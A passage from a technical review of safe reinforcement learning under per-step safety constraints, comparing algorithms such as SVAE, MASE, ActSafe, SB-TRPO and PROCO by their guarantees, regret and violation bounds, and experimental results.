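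The intervals in both theorems are valid only if W is large enough in every direction. With a linear link, the condition as printed requires only that W be invertible, but with the S-shaped logistic link it is hard to meet. Even with only three features and δ = 0.05, the 40 initial samples in Wachi and colleagues' second experiment could meet it only if the noise level were below about 0.03.

In the main experiment, the agent could see the features of a 7 by 7 block of cells in front of it and received 10 safety samples in advance. SPO-LF approached the best reward faster than two-stage methods that used the same features, and it took no unsafe actions in 100 runs. A version without the safety constraint learned even faster but averaged 3.4 unsafe actions. SPO-LF needed much less computation than the GP methods because the work of computing its confidence bounds depends on the number of features,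 not the number of states or readings. On grids of 150 by 150 cells, the GP methods didn't finish in a reasonable time.

The comparison with the original SNO-MDP approach is weak evidence of which method would do better on real terrain. Wachi and colleagues gave every cell a random feature vector and computed reward and safety as linear functions of it. This setup fits SPO-LF exactly, but it makes neighbouring cells unrelated, which violates the assumption behind a GP over positions.

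In the second experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without touching hazards in Safety-Gym, a standard set of test environments. Over 200 layouts, SPO-LF earned about as much reward as CPO and two Lagrangian methods and took no unsafe actions, while the other three took some as they learned. But SPO-LF had an easier task because it divided the area into 2,500 cells and planned with a known transition model, whereas the other methods had to learn to control the robot directly. Wachi and colleagues consider the algorithm "still far from practical" for real applications with continuous states and actions.

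## What can be guaranteed when transitions are random and unknown?

SafeMDP, GoOSE and SNO-MDP all assume that the agent knows exactly where each move leads. If a move can have several outcomes and the agent doesn't know their probabilities, it has to learn the transitions as well as the reward and the safety function. Theoretical work on this problem mostly divides learning into K episodes of H steps each, and the agent goes back to the starting state after every episode. It has to stay safe until the episode ends, but it doesn't need a safe way back.

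### The safe subgraph

When outcomes are random, an action is safe only if the agent can remain safe after every possible outcome. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, define this in cost form by working backwards from the end of the episode. Let c_t(s, a) be the cost of action a in state s at step t, and let W_{H+1} contain all states. Then, for t = H, H − 1, …, 1,

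A_t(s) = { a : c_t(s, a) ≤ τ and every possible successor of (s, a) is in W_{t+1} },

W_t = { s : A_t(s) is not empty }.

The states in W_t and their safe actions A_t(s) form the safe subgraph. The test for safety is the earlier test for viability, except that an action must pass it for every possible successor.

Suppose that in the running example, each move right has a 5% chance of carrying the agent two cells instead of one, though never past cell 7. Every action in cell 6 exceeds the limit, so cell 6 is never in W_t. Moving right from cell 4 usually leads to cell 5 but can lead to cell 6, so it is unsafe at every step except the last. Moving right from cell 3 is safe, because the agent ends up in cell 4 or 5 and can stay in either.

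The agent can now reach cell 5 safely only by slipping from cell 3. With γ = 0.9 and no time limit, its best safe policy is to go back and forth between cells 3 and 4 until it slips. This policy has a value of 17.0, compared with 39.2 when moves are reliable. The constraint must hold in every episode, so it rules out walking straight to cell 5, which would take the agent through cell 6 in 4.8% of episodes.

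The safe subgraph depends on which successors are possible, not on their probabilities. If the chance of slipping were one in a million, moving right from cell 4 would still be unsafe. The best safe value would be about 10, because the agent would almost never slip from cell 3 to cell 5. If the chance were exactly zero, the value would return to 39.2.

### Why the agent can't be sure what is possible

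Trying an action many times doesn't guarantee that the agent will see all its possible outcomes. An outcome with probability 0.01 has a 0.99^100, or about 0.37, chance of never occurring in 100 tries. The agent needs 299 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the outcome is dangerous, the agent learns of it only when it happens.

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) assumes that the agent knows which states each action can lead to, but not their probabilities. The paper argues that without this knowledge, no safe algorithm can have sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. An agent that allows for a dangerous outcome that can't happen may avoid the best action forever, while an agent that overlooks one that can happen will eventually violate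 the constraint.

In cell 4, an agent that wrongly expects slipping never moves right, so its value is 10 instead of 39.2 in every episode, while an agent that wrongly rules out slipping sometimes lands in cell 6. A designer may be able to establish in advance which slips are possible without knowing how often they happen, for example by showing that the wheels can never slide more than one extra cell.

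### No violations, given prior knowledge

Some algorithms guarantee that, with high probability, the agent never violates the constraint during learning, but the designer has to supply a safe way to behave from the start.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) assumes that the agent knows one safe action in every state, along with its cost. It also assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. In each episode, the paper's algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, computes an upper confidence bound on the cost of every action and keeps the actions whose bound is within the limit. The agent then picks the remaining action with the highest optimistic value. The known safe action always qualifies, so the agent always has at least one action to pick.

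Since every state has a safe action, no state can be a trap, and the agent can check each step separately. The running example doesn't fit this setting, because cell 6 has no safe action.

Amani and colleagues also need the features to be "star-convex". For every action, there must be other actions whose features lie all along the straight line between that action's features and those of the known safe action. A throttle has this property because the agent can open it slightly, measure the cost and then open it a little more. With two unrelated buttons, the agent can't learn about the other button by pressing the safe one, so it never presses the other. Amani and colleagues give a similar example with a limit of 2, but costs in their model never exceed 1, so the agent would know that both actions are safe. The example works with a limit of 0.5 and a true cost of 0.3 for the untested action.

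Let Δ be the smallest margin by which the known safe actions stay below the limit. The algorithm multiplies its exploration bonus by κ = 2H/Δ + 1 because the agent needs extra optimism when the best action is not yet certified safe. The regret bound also contains κ, which is 201 when H = 10 and Δ = 0.1. If the agent doesn't know how far the safe action stays below the limit, it can first play that action at least 16 ln K/Δ² times to estimate the margin. For K = 10,000 and Δ = 0.1, this is about 14,700 times per state and step, more than the number of episodes.

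A variant for random policies does not require star-convexity. The agent can take the untested action with a small probability and the safe one otherwise, which has the same effect as opening the throttle slightly. But this limits only the expected cost of each step, so the agent may exceed the limit whenever it takes the untested action.

Shi and colleagues allow states to be unsafe too. Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, starts from a known safe subgraph, in effect a policy for which every possible transition is safe. It then runs the backward recursion with upper confidence bounds on costs, so it admits an action only if all its possible successors also have certified actions. Besides known successors and star-convexity, the theorem requires that rewards be known and that similar actions have similar rewards and consequences. Shi and colleagues use a different linear model because, they say, the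 agent in Amani and colleagues' model can eventually reach every state from every other. That isn't true in general, since any finite MDP fits that model if each state-action pair has its own feature, including an MDP in which some states are unreachable.

The two algorithms have the same regret bound apart from constants and logarithms. Shi and colleagues also prove that any safe algorithm has a regret of at least

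max( dH√K / (16√2), H / (24Δ²) )

on some problem, where Δ is the margin of the known subgraph, less the amount by which the cost can vary between outcomes of one action. An episode yields a reward of at most H, so for Δ = 0.01 the second term is worth about 417 episodes at full reward. This shows that a small margin is expensive at first. But the second term doesn't grow with K, while the regret bound for LSVI-NEW divides the whole √K term by Δ. The lower bound therefore doesn't settle whether a small margin has to slow learning permanently.

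Zuo and colleagues place a 2025 paper by Roknilamouki and colleagues in the same group. The paper studies linear MDPs with non-convex feature spaces, and its method also ensures safety with high probability and relies on known safe actions or policies.

### Few violations, without prior knowledge

An agent with no known safe policy can't avoid all violations, but it can limit their total. The measure is the step-wise violation

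Σ max( c_t(s_t, a_t) − τ, 0 ), summed over all steps of all episodes.

Safe steps don't cancel unsafe ones here, as they can under a limit on the average.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) study finite MDPs in which the cost depends only on the state. They assume only that some safe policy exists from the starting state. Their algorithm, SUCBVI, starts with an empty list of successors for each action and uses lower confidence bounds on costs, so every action looks safe at first. After each episode, it adds newly observed successors to the lists and repeats the backward recursion. The agent picks the most promising policy among those that still look safe.

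The agent needs about 1/x² noisy readings to recognise a state whose cost exceeds the limit by x, so the violation in that state adds up to about 1/x. If x is so small that the agent makes n visits without recognising the danger, the violation is at most about √n. Summing over S states, with KH steps in total, gives a violation bound of order √(SHK).

Unexpected successors add a second term. There are at most S²AH combinations of state, action, step and successor, where A is the number of actions. Each combination can be unexpected only once and can spoil at most H steps, so the term is at most S²AH². For a problem the size of the running example, with S = 8, A = 4 and H = 10, this is 25,600. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the √K term exceeds it only after about 8 million episodes.

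Xiong and colleagues also prove that this growth is unavoidable. Any algorithm that keeps its expected regret below HK/24 on every problem must have a violation of order √(SHK) on some problem.

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, use linear MDPs, which can have infinitely many states. Their agent doesn't know any safe action, but at least one must exist in every state. LSVI-AE, their algorithm, picks the action with the highest

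Q(s, a) − Z · max( ĉ(s, a) − τ, 0 ),

where Q is an optimistic value and ĉ an optimistically low cost estimate. The weight Z never falls. It rises by the size of each violation and is at least about k in episode k. Since Q is at most H, the agent soon stops accepting an estimated excess above about H/k if any action looks safe. By contrast, an ordinary Lagrange multiplier falls after safe steps, which lets the agent offset later violations against them.

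Wei and colleagues call this "aggressive exploration", because trying doubtful actions early makes most later episodes safer. The cost function can be nonlinear. If it has a bounded RKHS norm, the violation is of order Hγ_K√K, where γ_K is the maximum information gain discussed in the section on assumptions.

The table compares the five algorithms, leaving out constants and logarithms. Δ is the margin of the known safe behaviour in the first two rows, and the smallest amount by which an unsafe cost exceeds the limit in the last two.

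| Algorithm | What the agent knows or what must exist | Regret | Step-wise violation | Violation if unsafe costs exceed the limit by at least Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUCB-QVI (Amani and colleagues) | known safe action in every state | H³√(d³K) / Δ | 0 | 0 |
| LSVI-NEW (Shi and colleagues) | known safe subgraph and successors | H³√(d³K) / Δ | 0 | 0 |
| LSVI-AE (Wei and colleagues) | a safe action exists in every state | H²√(d³K) | H√(dK) | no separate bound |
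| SUCBVI (Xiong and colleagues) | a safe policy exists | H²√(SAK) | √(SHK) + S²AH² | S/Δ + S²AH² |
| SVAE (Zuo and colleagues) | a safe policy exists | at most S√(AH³K) + S²AH² | H√(SAK) + S²AH² | SAH/Δ + S²AH² |

Xiong and colleagues' main theorem gives a regret bound for SUCBVI that is a factor of √H smaller than the one in the table. But their exploration bonuses, which are H/√n for each state, action and step, add up to the larger bound, which also appears in their abstract. Wei and colleagues' comparison omits the factor κ from SLUCB-QVI's regret bound, which makes it look equal to LSVI-AE's.

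### How SVAE works

SVAE (Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration) extends SUCBVI's approach to random rewards and to costs that depend on the action and the step. It performs three computations before each episode.

1. For each state, action and step, it computes a lower bound on the cost, ĉ − √(2ι/n), where n is the number of readings and ι is a logarithmic term.
2. It runs the backward recursion with these lower bounds and the successors seen so far. With high probability, the resulting candidate subgraph contains the whole true safe subgraph.
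3. It estimates the value of every action optimistically and chooses the best action in the candidate subgraph. If a state has no candidate action left, it chooses among all actions.

The agent then follows this policy for one episode and updates the estimates.

The exploration bonus in the third computation depends on how much the observed rewards and the values of the observed successor states vary. If they hardly vary, the bonus falls roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n, so the agent spends less time on actions whose values it has already estimated well.

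SVAE doesn't adapt the cost bounds in this way, because low observed variance can be misleading. Suppose the limit is 0.01 and an action has a cost of 1 with probability 2% and no cost otherwise. The action is unsafe because its average cost is twice the limit, but the agent has a 36% chance of seeing no cost in 50 tries, in which case the observed variance is zero.

The violation bound follows from the same calculation as for SUCBVI. SVAE keeps a separate cost average for each of the SAH combinations of state, action and step, and divides the KH readings among them, which gives the term √(SAH · KH) = H√(SAK). The remaining term, S²AH², grows only logarithmically with K.

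### How hard is it to identify the unsafe actions?

Zuo and colleagues measure this with a quantity called safety identification complexity. For an unsafe action whose own cost exceeds the limit, it is

κ_t(s, a) = 1 / ( c_t(s, a) − τ )².

If the action's own cost is acceptable but it can lead to a state without safe actions, then

κ_t(s, a) = min over such successors s' of κ_{t+1}(s') / P(s' | s, a),

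where κ_{t+1}(s') is the sum over all the unsafe actions in s'. The complexity C of the whole problem is the sum of κ over all unsafe actions in states that a safe policy can reach. (This κ is unrelated to the bonus factor in SLUCB-QVI.)

In the running example, with costs scaled from 0 to 1, cell 6 exceeds the limit by 0.136, so each of its three actions contributes about 54, for a total of 161. Moving right from cell 5 leads to cell 6 with probability 0.95, so its complexity is about 170. Moving right from cell 4 leads there with probability 0.05, so its complexity is about 3,200. The agent needs the same readings from cell 6 in both cases, but it reaches that cell much less often from cell 4.

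SVAE's regret is at most of order

√( SAH · min(V, K·Var*) ) + S√( AH³ · min(K, C) ) + S²AH².

Var* is the largest variance of an episode's total reward under any safe policy, and V is the total variance that the agent encounters before its first unsafe action in each episode. The first term therefore measures how hard it is to learn the rewards, and the second measures how hard it is to identify unsafe actions. If C is finite and Var* is zero, the regret grows only logarithmically with K.

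Zuo and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(SAHK · Var*) + √(SAH · min(K, C)) and conclude that both kinds of difficulty are unavoidable. The evidence for the second kind is limited because the theorem covers only problems with C up to SAH/64. In this range, the C term in SVAE's upper bound is smaller than the constant term S²AH², so the lower bound doesn't establish whether the C term has the right form when C is large. A separate result supports the definition of κ by showing that, on a family of tree-shaped problems, any reliable rule for eliminating an unsafe action needs a number of tries at least proportional to κ.

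### When constraints make rewards easier to learn

A safety constraint can remove actions with random consequences. If the rewards under the remaining policies vary less, the agent needs fewer episodes to find the best of those policies.

One of Zuo and colleagues' test problems isolates this effect. The first step offers a choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and three gambles. Each gamble leads to one of two states with equal probability. The rewards in the two states are 0.4 and 0.4 for the first gamble, 0.25 and 0.55 for the second, and 0.1 and 0.7 for the third. Changing only the costs changes which gamble is safe. If the first gamble is the safe one, the next state is random but the reward isn't, so Var* is 0. If the third is the safe one, Var* is 0.09.

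More generally, they show that random transitions contribute at most ¼D²B to the variance of a safe policy's total reward. B is the largest number of random transitions on any safe path, and D is the largest difference in value between two possible next states after an action that the policy takes. A constraint can reduce this bound by lowering B or D.

It can also raise D by removing a predictable route and leaving a random one, as the running example with slipping shows. If the agent ignores safety, its best route from cell 3 goes down into the pit and on to cell 7, without any randomness. Under the constraint, it has to keep trying to slip by moving right from cell 3. Each attempt leads either to cell 5, with a value of 50, or to cell 4, with a value of 17.0.

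Xiong and colleagues prove that constraints can make learning harder in another way. They construct problems on which an unconstrained agent has regret well below √K, but any agent that also keeps its violations low has regret of at least order √K on one of them.

### SVAE's experiments

In the main experiment, an agent crosses a 5 by 5 grid from left to right in episodes of 20 steps. It sometimes slips sideways, and the direct route crosses a boundary where actions cost 0.7 to 0.85, above the limit of 0.6. The experiment covers eight such grids, with 10,000 episodes on each. Unsafe policies can earn more than any safe one, which can make ordinary regret negative, as it was for SVAE. Zuo and colleagues therefore use "strong regret", which counts only episodes in which the agent's policy is worse than the best safe policy.

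| Method | Strong regret | Step-wise violation |
|---|---|---|
| SVAE | 1,428 | 1,426 |
| SUCBVI | 2,590 | 1,546 |
| MVP-V (no safety constraint) | 34,020 | 2,816 |

SVAE had clearly lower regret than SUCBVI but was only slightly safer. Its violation per episode fell from 0.383 in the first 500 episodes to 0.047 in the last 500. Since each unsafe action in this experiment exceeds the limit by 0.1 to 0.25, the agent was still taking an unsafe action about once every two to five episodes at the end.

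A second experiment tests the identification complexity C. A tempting action leads, with probability p, to a trap where both available actions exceed the limit by Δ, which gives C = 2/(pΔ²).

| p | Δ | C | Times the agent took the tempting action | Visits to the trap | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 125 | 117 | 46.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 932 | 46.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.3 | 111 | 127 | 26 | 7.8 |
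| 0.20 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,057 | 214 | 21.4 |

Making the trap rarer didn't increase the total violation, because the agent needed the same number of visits to recognise it and only took longer to make them. Making the excess smaller did increase the total, because the number of visits needed grew faster than the harm of each visit shrank.

Zuo and colleagues also tested two parts of the algorithm separately. Without the backward recursion, the agent recognised a trap three steps ahead but still entered the branch leading to it about 9,900 more times, whereas with the recursion it never entered again. Adapting the transition bonus to the observed variance helped much less, preventing only about one wrong choice in 10,000 episodes of the problem with the three gambles.

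The researchers shrank the confidence intervals in these runs, so the results don't test the theorems directly. On the grids, they multiplied the cost intervals by 0.3 and the exploration bonuses by 0.0003. In the trap experiment, they multiplied the cost intervals by 0.17. The number of readings needed grows with the square of the interval's width, so the full intervals would require about 35 times as many. With that requirement, the agent would not have ruled out the tempting action within 10,000 episodes in the two harder cases in the table.

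### What sublinear violation allows

Some papers use a weaker measure that also prevents good episodes from offsetting bad ones. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) studies problems in which losses and constraints can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. It bounds both regret and "hard" violation by order √K, without assuming that any policy meets the limit with room to spare. But it measures violation as the amount by which an episode's expected total cost exceeds its limit, so good steps can still offset a bad step in the same episode. In the original running example, the route through cell 6 had a total cost of 5.10 against a limit of 8.64, so an agent could take it in every episode with a hard violation of zero.

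Even with the stricter step-wise measure, a bound of order √K allows the total violation to grow without limit. If the total is exactly √K after K episodes, it is 10 after 100 episodes, 100 after 10,000 and 1,000 after a million, while the average per episode falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. One violation of size 1 also adds as much to the total as a hundred violations of size 0.01.

This is acceptable when each violation does little harm and the operator can repair or absorb it. A warehouse robot that brushes against shelves or a motor that runs slightly too hot can keep learning, and the harm from the violations becomes negligible compared with the benefit of many good episodes. The designer should still check that the harm is roughly proportional to the excess, since the bound limits the excess.

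A bound on the total violation over K episodes offers no protection when a single violation can be fatal. SUCBVI and SVAE treat unfamiliar states as safe, so in the running example the agent would enter cell 6 early on to reach the reward of 9 in cell 7. It would need repeated visits to confirm that cell 6 is unsafe, which is impossible if the first visit destroys the rover. For such a task, the designer has to provide a safe policy and a reliable list of possible outcomes before learning starts, or let the agent make its fatal mistakes in a simulator.

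## How well does the threshold hold with neural networks and large state spaces?

Agents that use neural networks can handle camera images and robots with dozens of joints and sensors, which are far too complex for SafeMDP and SNO-MDP, but their safety guarantees are weaker. Some methods keep the agent within a limit during training, but the limit is usually on total cost. Others are designed to prevent all violations, but only after training, and on the harder tasks up to a third of episodes still contain a violation.

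### Why the earlier guarantees don't carry over

To compute exact GP intervals, the agent must invert a matrix with one row per reading, so the computation grows with the cube of the number of readings. The rover in the SafeMDP experiment took 525 readings, while a typical training run with neural networks takes 5 million steps. With a reading at every step, the computation would grow almost a trillionfold, and the matrix alone would fill about 200 terabytes. Approximate GPs are fast enough because they summarise the readings in a small number of representative points, but the theorems for exact GPs don't cover them.

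In a large state space, the agent can't list all the safe states. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) train simulated robots whose state consists of up to 88 numbers. A grid with only ten values for each of the 88 numbers would have 10⁸⁸ cells.

A neural network can handle large state spaces, but its estimates come without a valid error bound. A common substitute is to train several networks on the same data and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty. But the networks can agree and all be wrong, especially where there is little data. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) adds that a network with random initial weights can't realistically keep an agent safe without some prior knowledge.

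### Correcting each action

One approach leaves the learning algorithm alone and checks its actions. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, place a "safety layer" between the policy and the machine. Before training, a neural network learns from random actions how strongly an action a affects the cost of the next state s':

c(s') ≈ c(s) + wᵀa, where w depends on s.

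If the predicted cost is above the limit τ, the layer replaces a with the nearest action that meets the limit. With a single constraint, this is

a − w · max( 0, c(s) + wᵀa − τ ) / (wᵀw).

Suppose the current cost is 0.5, w is 0.4 and the limit is 0.7. An action of 1 has a predicted cost of 0.9, so the layer reduces the action to 0.5, which lowers the predicted cost to 0.7.

The correction takes almost no computation and works with any algorithm that produces continuous actions. But the linear prediction can be wrong, and it covers only one step. Like a filter based on g − h, the layer would let the rover drive into the pit with loose sand. As and colleagues also object that safety filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration, so the agent isn't guaranteed to find a good policy.

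### Stopping before a violation

MASE, the 2023 algorithm by Wachi and colleagues, adds an emergency stop. At step t the agent may take only actions for which

μ(s, a) + Γ(s, a) ≤ b_t,

where μ is the estimated cost, Γ is the margin of error and b_t is the current limit. If the agent reaches a state where no action qualifies, it stops and begins a new episode from the starting state. It also receives a penalty for the action that led there, equal to a constant divided by the smallest Γ in the new state. Early in training, when Γ is large and many stops are false alarms, the penalty is therefore small. As the estimates improve, the agent recalculates the penalties in its stored data.

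If the margins of error are valid, every action the agent takes is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever learning algorithm chooses among the permitted actions. The emergency stop is a strong assumption because it gives the agent a safe way out of every state, so the agent needs neither viability nor a safe way back. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that such stops may be too expensive in remote or hazardous places, and suggest that the agent could learn to return to the start by itself.

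The cost must also reflect the outcome of an action. If the cost in the running example depended only on the present state, the agent could move from cell 5 to cell 6, find that every action there has a cost above the limit, and stop. It would have taken no action above the limit, so the episode would count as safe under the theorem, even though the rover is in cell 6.

A second theorem shows that the penalty doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the margins of error are small enough and the penalty is larger than V_max/γ^H, where H is the episode length. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and Safety Gym's usual 1,000 steps, the penalty would have to exceed 2.3 million, but the penalty listed in the paper's settings is 1.

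Wachi and colleagues also state a safety theorem for exact GPs, but its formula in effect squares the interval multiplier of Chowdhury and Gopalan, so a multiplier of 7 becomes 49. For a norm of at least 1, this is conservative and makes the agent extremely cautious. The theorem doesn't cover the deep GP used in their experiments, a layered approximation with 128 representative points.

### What MASE's experiments tested

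In the main experiments, a simulated robot in Safety Gym has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Each unsafe step adds 1 to a total that must not exceed 20 per episode, so b_t is the remaining budget. MASE stayed within the budget in every episode, including during training. Sauté RL exceeded it in some episodes, and CPO and a Lagrangian method exceeded it repeatedly. MASE earned less reward than these methods once training had converged.

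These results are weak evidence that the uncertainty estimate helps. MASE caps an action's estimated cost at 1, so every action passes the check as long as at least 1 unit of the budget remains. A rule that counted unsafe steps and stopped the episode when less than 1 unit remained would also have met the limit.

For the same reason, an emergency stop can occur only after at least 20 unsafe steps, if the code follows the published formulas. The agent made an emergency stop in 154 of 500 episodes with a simple robot called Point, and in 397 of 500 with a car-like robot. In the last 100 episodes, it still stopped 24 times with Point and 46 times with the car-like robot. The agent therefore met its budget in every episode but often used nearly all of it.

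The settings also list a discount of 0.99 for safety costs. With this discount, an agent that stays safe for the first 161 steps could spend the rest of the episode in hazards without exceeding the budget.

Wachi and colleagues tested a threshold at every step in a smaller experiment, on 100 random grids of 20 by 20 cells. When the threshold was fixed, MASE behaved exactly like SNO-MDP, and neither violated it. When the threshold changed over time, SNO-MDP violated it in 87 episodes because it isn't designed for changing thresholds. MASE never violated it and earned 2.4 times as much reward as SNO-MDP.

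In Safety Gym, a method that ends the episode immediately after a violation learned about as fast as MASE but exceeded the limit in most episodes.

### Exploring with a learned world model

In ActSafe, the agent knows the reward and cost functions but not how its actions change the state. It learns a model of the transitions and keeps track of all models that are consistent with its data. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost stays within the budget d even under the worst of these models:

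max over plausible models f of J_c(π, f) ≤ d.

The agent can apply this test to one policy at a time, without listing the safe states or policies. For a fixed number of episodes, it chooses the safe policy that passes through the states where the model is most uncertain. This makes the model more precise and brings more policies within the budget. After those episodes, the agent maximises reward.

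As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected total cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes that a Gaussian process can model the transitions, that the noise is normally distributed, and that the designer provides some safe policies to start from. After enough episodes, the agent's policy is within ε of the best one it could certify. The bound on the number of episodes needed grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

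With a budget of zero, this limit is as strict as a threshold at every step, because costs can't be negative. As and colleagues test this case on a pendulum, where the cost is the amount by which the angular speed exceeds 6. In this report's notation, g is minus the angular speed and h is −6. ActSafe didn't violate the constraint in ten episodes of exploration, while a version that relied on the average prediction and a method that ignored safety both did. ActSafe's caution reduced its reward somewhat.

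The theorem doesn't apply to a budget of zero, however, because normally distributed noise has no upper limit. Every policy would have some chance of exceeding the speed limit, so the safe starting policies that the theorem requires wouldn't exist. The implementation also simplifies the test by taking the worst of a sample of simulated trajectories and adding a large penalty if that trajectory exceeds the budget.

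For robots that see only camera images, As and colleagues replace the GP with several neural networks and add a hand-tuned multiple of the networks' disagreement to the predicted cost. They enforce the budget with an optimiser whose penalty rises steeply as the estimated cost approaches the limit. The policy has 750,000 parameters, whereas the methods with comparable proofs work only for controllers with a few parameters.

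In Safety Gym, the image-based version has a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Violations don't count during the first 200,000 of the 5 million training steps, which are a warm-up period. After that, ActSafe exceeded its budget much less than CPO and two other methods that learn a world model, though it earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, one of those two. The budget applies to an average over 50 episodes, so single episodes can exceed it even when the average doesn't.

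A simulator can replace the warm-up. In another experiment, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one environment and then continued in a second with different motors and floor friction. Without the pessimistic costs and the special optimiser, the agent sometimes exceeded the budget in the second environment.

### Aiming for zero cost after training

If training takes place in a simulator, only the final policy has to be safe. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, the 2023 method that limits the expected size of an episode's largest violation, is designed for such training. It includes the largest cost so far in the state and, at each step, counts only the increase in that maximum. Costs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 thus give increases of 0.2, 0.3 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 0.5. The agent can therefore limit the expected maximum with an algorithm designed for limits on expected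 totals.

Limiting the expected largest violation also limits how often large violations occur. In the running example, entering cell 6 violates the threshold by 0.3. If the expected largest violation is at most 0.01, at most 3.3% of episodes can include cell 6. The limit would have to be zero to rule out entering the cell.

SB-TRPO (Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation) sets the cost limit to zero. Like CPO, it changes the policy only slightly at each update. When no policy reachable in one update meets the limit, CPO uses the whole update to reduce cost, which can drive the agent away from good states. In the running example, an untrained agent that reaches cell 5 sometimes steps into cell 6. The quickest way to reduce this risk may be to avoid cell 5, although it would be better to learn to stay there. Wagner and colleagues describe a small MDP in which CPO makes this kind of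 mistake and never recovers.

SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to improve the reward. In practice, it computes one step that is best for reward and another that is best for cost, and mixes them. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With β = 0.75, the mixture must lower the cost by 1.5, so it is 83% cost step and 17% reward step.

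For an idealised version of the update in a finite MDP, Wagner and colleagues prove that the expected cost converges to the lowest possible value, which is zero if a safe policy exists. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the best value among the policies with that cost. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the policy may be unsafe at every stage before the limit. For the practical version, they prove only that a sufficiently small step reduces the cost, and that it doesn't reduce the reward if the cost step doesn't conflict with increasing the reward. Both results assume exact gradients, but the algorithm estimates them from samples.

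The experiments cover seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with 20 million training steps each. The table gives the percentage of episodes with at least one violation at the end of training. The "safe reward" in brackets is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 1% (7.5) | 1% (0.96) | 19% (11) |
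| Point Push | 21% (0.33) | 23% (−1.2) | 22% (−0.49) |
| Car Push | 29% (0.38) | 7% (−1.3) | 11% (−0.19) |
| Point Goal | 32% (1.6) | 14% (−1.3) | 21% (0.09) |
| Car Goal | 34% (1.4) | 18% (−0.73) | 25% (0.23) |
| Hopper Velocity | 0% (860) | 0% (880) | 40% (72) |
| Swimmer Velocity | 2% (48) | 1% (−3.8) | 67% (1.3) |

CPO was safer than SB-TRPO on three of the four Push and Goal tasks, but its policies earned less reward than a robot that never moved would. Such a robot would score about zero, because the reward in these tasks mostly measures progress towards the goal. None of the ten baselines was strictly better than SB-TRPO on both safety and reward in any task.

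SB-TRPO still violated the constraint in 21% to 34% of episodes on these four tasks, far from the zero cost in the theorem. Wagner and colleagues attribute the violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, and they recommend additional safeguards when the policy is in use. A higher β makes the policy safer but reduces its reward.

### Learning from data without violations

When no simulator is available, an agent may have to learn from recordings of careful operation. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where these recordings contain no violations. Such data can still include states that aren't viable. For example, an operator may have stopped a robot just before a collision that the robot could no longer have avoided by itself.

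The problem is harder because the safety function in this setting is only a yes/no label. In the running example, every label on the way from cell 2 to cell 5 would be "safe", so the labels wouldn't show that g is falling.

Their method, PROCO, gets the missing information from a written description of the constraint.

1. A large language model turns the description into a cost function, with instructions to label states close to a violation as unsafe too.
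2. The researchers check this function against the recorded data and 100 unsafe examples. If it misses an unsafe example or flags too many or too few safe states, the language model tries again.
3. Several neural networks learn the transitions from the recordings.
4. The agent simulates short continuations of the recorded situations and keeps those that end in a violation.
5. From the recordings and these simulated violations, it learns which states are viable, using the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues in cost form.

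The generous labelling in the first step works like a higher threshold h. The simulation has to predict fewer steps before it reaches an unsafe state, so its errors have less time to accumulate.

Labels also make the learned safety value measure the time to a violation instead of the margin above the threshold. Suppose a safe state has the label −1 and an unsafe one +1, and a positive value means that a violation is unavoidable. If the violation is n steps away, the value is 2γⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is positive only up to n = 68, so the agent overlooks violations that are further away. A state from which the agent can stay safe forever has the value −1, whether it is just above the threshold or far above it.

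Xue and colleagues prove that the agent recognises every non-viable state if three conditions hold: γ is close enough to 1, a violation follows any non-viable state within a fixed number of steps, and the true transitions are always among the networks' predictions. The last condition rarely holds, so they also derive a weaker bound that allows for model errors. These results cover only the hazards included in the cost function that the language model wrote.

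PROCO was added to three existing offline methods and tested on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. A policy counted as safe if its total cost per episode averaged at most 10.

| Method | Safe tasks, without → with PROCO | Average cost | Average normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 → 15 | 107 → 6 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 50 → 7 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 70 → 14 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

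Simply imitating the violation-free recordings led to an average cost of 44 and wasn't safe on any task. PROCO is much safer, but it gives up half to almost three quarters of the reward. Safety was clearly worse without the checks that use the 100 unsafe examples and the recorded data, so the results don't show that the method works without any examples of violations.

### How often did the agents violate the threshold?

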